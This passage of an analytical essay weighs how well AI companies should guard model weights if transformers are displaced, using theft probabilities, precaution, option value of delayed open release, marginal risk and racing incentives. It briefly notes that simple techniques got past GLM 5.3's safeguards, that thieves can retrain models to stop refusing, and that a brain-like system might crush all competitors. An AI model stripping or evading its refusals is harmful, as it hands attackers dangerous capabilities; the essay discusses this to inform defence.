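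### A successor that trains on a gaming card

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to need very little computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that roughly one consumer gaming card could train a brain-like system from scratch and run it at human level and human speed. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. The guess rests largely on Byrnes's views about which computations the brain performs.

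Byrnes also expects that it will take very little work to get from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence. Language models learn by imitating human text, so they become useful early but have trouble going beyond what people know. Byrnes compares the successor to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. Reaching human understanding would be the hard part. After that, developers could add more neurons, run the system faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

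This reasoning leads Byrnes to estimate 0 to 30 person-years of research for a gap that *AI 2027* assumes would take millions. Crossing it would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run. Developers might never release a product that needed securing, because they would gain more from improving the system than from selling an early version. Once people knew how to build such a system, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train their own.

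Byrnes's figures imply a low price. Training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a thousandth of that is $2 \times 10^{22}$. The training would cost about $34,000 to $67,000 on the data-centre chip that Denain and Wu assume, running at a quarter of its peak speed and rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. It would take three months on ten chips or nine days on a hundred, and Byrnes expects it to take a couple of weeks.

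At that price, guarding the weights would achieve very little once the method was public. A thief would save roughly the price of a car and get the system a few weeks early. The thief could also steal it from many other groups. Suppose 10,000 others had trained the system, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of losing it to a particular thief within a year. The thief would have a 99.995% chance of getting it from at least one of them. If a company cut its own risk of theft from 20% to 15%, the thief's overall chance of getting the system would fall by about two in a million.

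Secrecy about the method would matter far more, because keeping it secret for an extra year would delay all those groups by a year. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would require one group or consortium to have a long lead, keep its algorithms very secret, and use the lead for testing. Byrnes expects this to gain months at best, and the group would have to protect the kind of knowledge that leaks most easily. Parts of the method might already be public, since Byrnes expects progress to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and considers regulation of that work too unlikely to be worth discussing.

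While the method was still secret, a company would have good reason to guard its weights too. A system that keeps learning has to run its learning algorithm, so anyone who took a complete working copy would probably get the method as well. The file would also be small enough to fit in the memory of a top gaming card, which is about 32 gigabytes, or roughly a sixtieth of what a trillion-weight model takes up. Limits on outgoing data would therefore have to be much stricter. Byrnes also thinks such a system could gain the power to crush all its competitors. If so, even a few weeks' head start could matter enormously.

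### Whether expensive versions would come first

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that weaker versions of the new paradigm would appear before one that is powerful and takes little compute to train. Developers might combine these weaker versions with language models, and progress might then roughly follow existing trends. The commenter expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

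The commenter's main example is Go. Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and they became quite strong by imitating people before AlphaZero learned without human games. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the same ratio held for Byrnes's system, a superhuman version would cost between $1 million and $20 million.

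The commenter expects slower gains in practice, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability around the level of top people. If that rate applied to the whole improvement, which is 5.5 standard deviations in the Go example, the superhuman version would need nearly 40,000 times as much compute and cost $1.3 to $2.6 billion. Few groups could afford that, so its weights would be well worth guarding.

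Early versions might also be inefficient. The commenter imagines one that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. If the first version needed 1,000 times as much as Byrnes's estimate, its training would take as many operations as GPT-4's. If better techniques then halved the requirement every eight months, as they have for language models, the requirement would take more than six years to fall to Byrnes's estimate. Guarding the weights would be valuable at first and become less valuable as training required less compute.

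Byrnes doesn't accept language models as a guide to that rate. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that their long series of efficiency gains, to the extent that they are real, comes from a reliance on data and compute that a brain-like system wouldn't share. Byrnes also can't see what bottleneck would keep a system that already does impressive work from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. The commenter answers that making the algorithm efficient would itself take a long time.

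The brain's evolution somewhat supports the commenter's view. Evolution works through small changes that usually have to be useful on their own, so incomplete versions of the brain's algorithm should be able to do something useful. But engineers who copied the brain piece by piece might add the essential part last, and their systems might do little until then.

An expensive first stage seems more likely than not. Companies with huge data centres would have good reason to try an inefficient version as soon as it looked promising, and the resulting weights would be worth protecting until training became cheap. Byrnes could still be right about how cheap training eventually becomes.

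The table treats each of these properties separately, but a successor might combine several. For example, it might need a data centre for its first training and then learn from its users.

| Kind of successor | What the weights save a thief | Cost of running them | Who else could train it | What most needs guarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends heavily on each answer | Little at commercial scale, much for a few tasks | High | Anyone who can train today's models | Weights that make dangerous tasks possible |
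| Stores that computing in its weights | A great deal | Low | Few companies | Weights |
| Learns in use | Training, experience and perhaps secrets | Depends on the design | Few without similar users and time | Every experienced copy |
| New architecture that needs a data centre | About as much as today | Similar to today | Few companies | Weights, and the method while it is secret |
| Brain-like system that trains on a gaming card | A few weeks and tens of thousands of dollars | Very low | Tens of thousands of actors who know the method | The method |

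## Precaution, irreversibility and the cost of security

A company has to decide how well to guard its weights, and whether to publish them, before it knows whether transformers will lose their lead. Some of these choices are permanent. The company could weigh each outcome by its probability, or it could guard against the worst one. Economists have also worked out when it is better to delay a permanent step until more is known. But security has downsides too, and a rule that ignores them can lead to protection that does more harm than good.

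### Deciding with a rough forecast

The formula for the marginal value of protection calculates an expected value, multiplying what a choice would bring under each forecast by that forecast's probability and adding up the results. For a change of paradigm, these probabilities are little more than guesses. The economist John Maynard Keynes listed "the obsolescence of a new invention" among the things for which nobody can calculate a probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes him in a discussion of decisions where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Lindy's law does give transformers a 25% chance of being displaced within three years. But as the philosopher Jon Elster pointed out, a political scientist could also give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and nobody would act on it.

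A rough range is often enough to make a decision. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth having even though nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall.

The same reasoning applies to weight security. As an invented example, suppose a security measure costs 30 and prevents expected losses of 100 if today's recipe keeps its lead, but only 10 if something soon displaces it. The company gains 70 in the first case and loses 20 in the second, so the measure is worth buying unless the chance of displacement is above about 78%. Someone who puts that chance at 15% and someone who puts it at 25% should both buy it. The forecast matters for measures whose benefits barely exceed their cost. If this measure prevented losses of only 35 when today's recipe kept its lead, it would be worth buying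 only if the chance of displacement were below 20%, so the first person should buy it and the second should not.

### Guarding against the worst outcome

Under the maximin rule, you ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. One either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems wiser. Protecting model weights seems to involve the same kind of choice. Strong security at worst wastes a lot of money, while weak security at worst lets a thief use the model to kill many people.

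Following John Rawls, Gardiner limits the rule to cases where reliable probabilities are missing, the worst outcome is intolerable, and the chooser cares little about the gains given up. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein objects that people usually care a great deal about what they give up. For example, eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also eliminate large gains in health and wealth. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions.

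Maximin also makes the forecast almost irrelevant, even though there is some evidence about how long transformers will last. As long as continuity is possible, the worst outcome includes a thief with a powerful, up-to-date model, so maximin leads to the same decision whether the chance of continuity is 1% or 99%.

Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what must be given up to avoid it. A company can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. Reducing the number of employees who can access the weights means giving up little and prevents some thefts, so it is easily justified. Keeping every capable model closed forever would mean giving up far more, so whether that is justified depends on the probabilities.

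### When precaution forbids both choices

The best-known objection to precaution is that it can forbid everything. Strong versions of the precautionary principle demand regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that such a principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. He thinks people overlook this partly because they look at one danger at a time and neglect the side effects of preventing it.

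Applied to model weights, a strong precautionary rule would forbid both loose and strict security. Loose security might let someone steal a dangerous model, and strict security slows the safety research that might prevent an accident. The rule would also forbid releasing the weights openly, since attackers could use the model, and withholding them, since defenders could have used it too.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* collects replies to Sunstein's criticism of the principle. Alan Randall says Sunstein attacks a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe threats and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Daniel Steel offers a test for telling workable versions from paralysing ones. A workable version must not recommend against the same precaution it calls for, and it should favour the least burdensome precaution it can consistently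 recommend.

Steel also argues from history that governments have often delayed action on serious threats because the evidence was incomplete. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that regulators had often done nothing, or had taken mild steps that were easy to reverse, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. His cases come from health and the environment, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. But like those mild steps, security rules for weights are fairly easy to relax later, whereas a company can't undo the theft of its weights.

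These replies defeat the general objection, but Steel's test still has to be applied to each case. For example, the rule might be that a company should protect a model if theft could plausibly lead to mass deaths. That rule is consistent only if protection couldn't plausibly lead to mass deaths too. Strict security might lead to them by slowing safety research or encouraging a race, so the case for precaution depends partly on how serious those two dangers are.

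### What it is worth to wait

A company considering open release can also test the model for a while and decide later. In 1974 two papers on environmental economics worked out the value of such a delay, one by Claude Henry and the other *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a landowner could clear for farming. If the landowner waits, the forest turns out to be worth either 320 or 60, depending on what scientists find in it, and clearing it at that point brings 140. The landowner can then keep the forest if it is worth 320 and clear it if it is worth 60, but clearing it immediately would lose the chance of the 320.

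Publishing weights is like clearing the forest, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, and a loss of 150 as well if the model proves dangerous, which has probability $p$. Waiting six months reveals the truth but cuts the benefit to 7, because users get the model later and it is less advanced by then. The company would release the model after the wait only if it was safe. So the two choices are worth

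$$\text{release now: } 10 - 150p \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 7(1-p).$$

Releasing now is better than waiting only if $p$, the chance of danger, is below $3/143$, or about 2%. A company that ignored the option to wait would compare releasing now with never releasing, and would release at any $p$ below 6.7%. If $p$ is between 2% and 6.7%, it would therefore release when waiting is better. Maximin would rule out immediate release even if the chance of danger were one in a million.

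At a 3% chance of danger, releasing now is worth 5.5 and waiting is worth 6.79. The difference of 1.29 is the quasi-option value as the OECD defines it: the gain of 4.29 from learning whether the model is dangerous, minus the loss of 3 from the delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, uses "quasi-option value" for the gain from learning alone. Separating the two is useful because the gain depends on how good the tests are, while the loss depends on how fast the model becomes outdated.

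Six months of tests won't reveal everything. If they catch only half of all dangerous models, releasing now is better than waiting when the chance of danger is below 4.2%. If they catch fewer than about 31%, waiting is never the best choice, and the company should either release the model now or withhold it. The size of the loss matters even more. With perfect tests, raising the loss from 150 to 1,500 would lower the threshold for releasing now from 2% to 0.2%. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests with a similar result. The quasi-option value was real but mattered less than ordinary disagreements about what a forest is worth.

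Some harms appear only when people use a technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, concludes that learning about such harms generally favours faster adoption, because society discovers them sooner and can react. This is a good argument for letting people use a model through its developer's own service, where the developer can withdraw it, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights, which the developer cannot withdraw after discovering a harm.

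It therefore makes sense to release a model in stages. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a similar result for whole economies. When society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it is best to adopt it gradually, usually speeding up later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai employees helped write, reports that Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. The stages gave Z.ai time to learn, but simple techniques could still get past the model's safeguards.

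### How obsolescence changes the wait

The faster a model becomes outdated, the more waiting reduces the benefit. In the example, the benefit falls from 10 to 7 in six months, a decay rate of about 0.7 a year. The table shows how the decision changes if more or less of the benefit remains.

| Benefit left after six months | Releasing now beats waiting if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.7% |
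| 7 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 5.4% |

If a model's public benefit fell as fast as its share of revenue, only about 2 would be left after six months. If rivals improved at a third of their present speed, nearly 6 would be left, and the limit would fall from 5.4% to 2.9%. A plateau is therefore a reason to be more patient about open release, because the model will still be useful when the tests are finished. A 25% chance of displacement within three years has little effect over a six-month wait, raising the limit from 2.1% to 2.3% in the original example.

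Obsolescence can also reduce the loss. If another developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model, attackers will soon have the same ability anyway. If the release then adds only 30 to the damage instead of 150, releasing now is better than waiting as long as the chance of danger is no higher than 13%. The estimate of what others will publish can therefore affect the decision more than the forecast about transformers.

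### Measuring only the added risk

The framework for estimating this added damage comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It defines the marginal risk of an open model as the extra risk the model creates compared with closed models and existing tools, such as web search. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models, and looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily people could defend against the added risk and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

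Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to two threats. They found that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt the models to a particular person and run them on a laptop. For programs that find flaws in software, they judged the added risk to be low in 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't drastically change the balance between attack and defence. That judgement now looks dated, because GLM 5.3 can turn security fixes into working attacks. The framework has held up better than the judgement, because using it required them to state the assumption that later failed.

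The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. Tse and colleagues now use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. They want the most intensive tests, with outside audits, for open models that surpass the closed frontier. Models level with the frontier would get standard tests, and models well below it would get lighter ones. They also recommend testing what an attacker could get out of a model by retraining it, instead of how the model behaves as released.

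Comparing an open model with the best closed models is a questionable way to judge its misuse risk, though, because a developer can cut off a criminal who uses a closed model. An open model some months behind the closed frontier may therefore still be the most dangerous one a criminal can fully control. Comparing it with the best existing open model would be a better guide to the risk it adds.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, consider the downsides of withholding a model or cover unknown dangers. Tse and colleagues point out that when the framework is used repeatedly, each release can look acceptable next to the previous one while the total risk grows. If ten releases each independently add a 2% chance of a disaster, together they add about 18%. A leak makes this worse because, once stolen weights are public, later releases of similar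 models seem to add no risk, even though the world has become more dangerous. Good weight security therefore also keeps down the baseline risk against which later open releases are judged.

### Which mistakes a company can undo

A company that relies on the wrong forecast will protect its model weights either too much or too little. These mistakes differ in how much damage they do and in whether the company can repair it.

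| Mistake | What it costs | What the company can recover |
|---|---|---|
| It prepares for continuity and displacement comes | Money, and research time lost to security | Defences that also suit the successor |
| It prepares for displacement and continuity holds | Stolen weights that are still worth using | Its commercial lead, by releasing a better model |
| It guards the weights while insights leak | Part of its lead, and part of the value of guarding the weights | Its lead, by finding new techniques |
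| It publishes a model that proves dangerous | Whatever attackers do with it | Almost nothing |
| It withholds a model that was safe | The benefits of the months lost | Later benefits, by releasing it then |

Wrongly expecting a new paradigm to replace transformers is a worse error than wrongly expecting transformers to last. A company that overestimates how long transformers will last may waste money on security, but it can stop spending as soon as it sees the mistake. If it instead neglects security because it expects transformers to be replaced soon, it can't undo a theft of its weights, even by releasing a better model.

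Guarding the weights while insights leak is a subtler error, because the defences can appear to work. Suppose followers need four months to match a new model, and leaked techniques cut this to two. Someone who later stole the weights would then have only two months of exclusive use. If the harm from theft is proportional to that time, protecting the weights is worth half as much. The company can partly recover by finding new techniques, but if a follower uses the leaked ones to publish a dangerous model, nobody can undo the release.

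A developer can also reduce the permanent losses in advance. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences for open models. A thief can easily retrain a model to stop refusing requests, but adding knowledge that was left out of its training is much harder. In the studies they cite, filtering didn't make models worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering works equally well whether the weights are deliberately released or stolen, but it isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can still supply the model with the missing documents.

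### Security takes longer to build than a model stays current

In a February 2024 talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, cited a RAND estimate that some of the research needed to secure weights against states might take as long as five years. Companies have made progress since then, and AI may speed up the remaining work. But a security project that takes several years will mostly protect the models a company is training when the project ends, because better models will have replaced the ones that existed when it began.

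The value of such a project therefore depends on whether the models of its final years will need protection. At the hazard rate implied by a 25% chance of displacement within three years, today's recipe has a 38% chance of losing its lead within five. The project's value should be discounted by less than that, because most successors would also have weights worth guarding. Suppose that 20% of possible successors are so cheap to train that guarding their weights is pointless, and that the defences work equally well for the rest. The chance of displacement then lowers the project's value by only 8%. If the defences were only three quarters as useful for those other successors, the reduction would be 15%.

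Brundage also argues, without giving numbers, that some weights will always be worth protecting very well because they cost billions to train or contain sensitive data. Whether a particular model deserves that protection is a separate question from whether anyone should develop the technology. Brundage wants funding for technologies including confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data protected even from the people who operate the machine. When Brundage wrote, it didn't yet work for models as large as the ones companies sell, and nobody had tested it enough to trust it against serious attackers. Such a chip could protect many kinds of network, whereas a filter designed for a chatbot's typical questions and answers might need replacing when the system changes.

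A measure that is narrowly not worth buying can become worthwhile if some of the work can be reused after displacement. The measure that cost 30 and prevented losses of 35 under continuity or 10 under displacement was worth buying only if the chance of displacement was below 20%. If half the work carried over and the measure prevented losses of 20 under displacement, that limit would rise to 33%.

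Building in stages also helps. Suppose the company first spends 5 on research and design, then spends the other 25 only if transformers still lead. Even with no reuse, the plan is worth starting at any chance of displacement below 50%, as long as the company learns the answer before the second payment and the delay does little harm. Starting the slow, general work early thus gives the company the option to finish the project later. Waiting for a clear forecast before starting anything would save the 5 but postpone protection by the length of the wait. The OECD describes the same tension in climate policy, where money spent on prevention and damage from delay are both irreversible.

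### What security costs research

The biggest drawback of security is often lost time. Brundage notes that when a company lets fewer people use a model or discuss an algorithm, fewer people can contribute to the work. Requiring government clearance for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. If security cut research speed by half, or annoyed researchers into leaving for a competitor, no company could adopt it alone and stay competitive. Companies therefore add measures gradually.

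Even a small slowdown in research can cancel the commercial benefit of a security measure. Suppose a company leads its rival by six months, and a successful theft would wipe out the whole lead. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points saves an average of 0.9 months of the lead a year. If it also slows the company's research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. The measure protects the lead on balance only if it slows research by less than 7.5%. A measure that slows research more than that could still be justified, but only by the harm a thief could do with the model.

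The same restrictions hamper safety research, perhaps more than other work. Much of it involves testing the strongest available model to find out where it misbehaves, which takes broad access and many quick experiments. Tse and colleagues note that some research on alignment, and on how models work internally, requires direct access to the weights. A security team has good reason to be suspicious of a researcher who wants to copy large amounts of data about a model's internal activity out of the data centre, since that data might reveal the weights.

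Companies can reduce the burden of security through better design. Researchers can develop their methods on open-weight models, then run the final experiments on the protected model inside the secure system. This won't work for studying behaviour that only the strongest models show. Brundage proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for shared tools, such as tested designs for secure access, so that companies don't each have to invent their own. If all the leading companies adopted the same measures, each would lose less ground to the others.

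The financial cost is harder to estimate. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* offers a guess that the highest level of security would take about a third of a company's budget. Anthropic recently spent nearly $10 billion in a quarter on computing and infrastructure, and a third of that would be about $13 billion a year. If Anthropic followed the rule that a company should spend at most 37% of its expected loss on security, it would have to expect losses of at least $36 billion a year from theft to justify that spending. The share probably doesn't stay at a third as companies grow, because many security costs don't rise in proportion to the number of chips. The guess was also made when AI companies were much smaller.

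### Whether secure weights encourage a race

One objection to better security is that it could make AI more dangerous by speeding up development. *Hot Take*, a short forum post, imagines a world where anyone can steal any model. Nobody would invest much in training one, because it would bring no profit or military advantage. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a strong reason to race.

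Security makes winning the race to build the best model more valuable and losing it worse. Suppose having the best model alone is worth 100 to a country, sharing it with a rival is worth 40 to each, and going without is worth nothing. If the loser has a 60% chance of stealing the model, winning is worth 64 on average and losing is worth 24, a gap of 40. If security cuts the chance of theft to 30%, winning is worth 82 and losing is worth 12. The gap grows to 70, which gives both countries more reason to race.

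The post itself weakens this argument by noting that OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round even though several governments could probably have stolen its models. Investors evidently don't need secure weights to expect a large return. One likely reason is that a thief can't easily take a company's customers without enough chips to serve them. Better security might still increase investment somewhat, but poor security hasn't reduced it much.

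Even perfect security wouldn't give the winner sole possession for long, because open-weight developers usually catch up within months. A lead that short makes winning much less valuable, unless the leader can use its AI to pull far ahead in that time. The objection is strongest in that case, but theft would also be most dangerous then, because a thief could pull ahead too.

Weak security can also make a race worse. A leader that pauses to test a dangerous model gains little if someone can steal the model and carry on without testing it. Anthropic delayed training partly to give itself time to secure the weights. With secure weights, a leader can slow down without losing its model to a less careful rival, though it may still choose not to slow down.

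The racing argument also applies mainly to security against rival states and companies. *Hot Take* sets misuse aside and concedes that anyone who worries mainly about misuse has a much stronger case for security. Keeping a model from a criminal gang hardly changes what a country would gain by building AGI first. Precaution therefore clearly supports defences strong enough to stop criminals, by Steel's test. State-proof security meets that test less easily, because it could add to the pressure to race. It would be safer if the leading developers also agreed to limit how fast they advance, so that making a lead more secure didn't increase the incentive to race for it.
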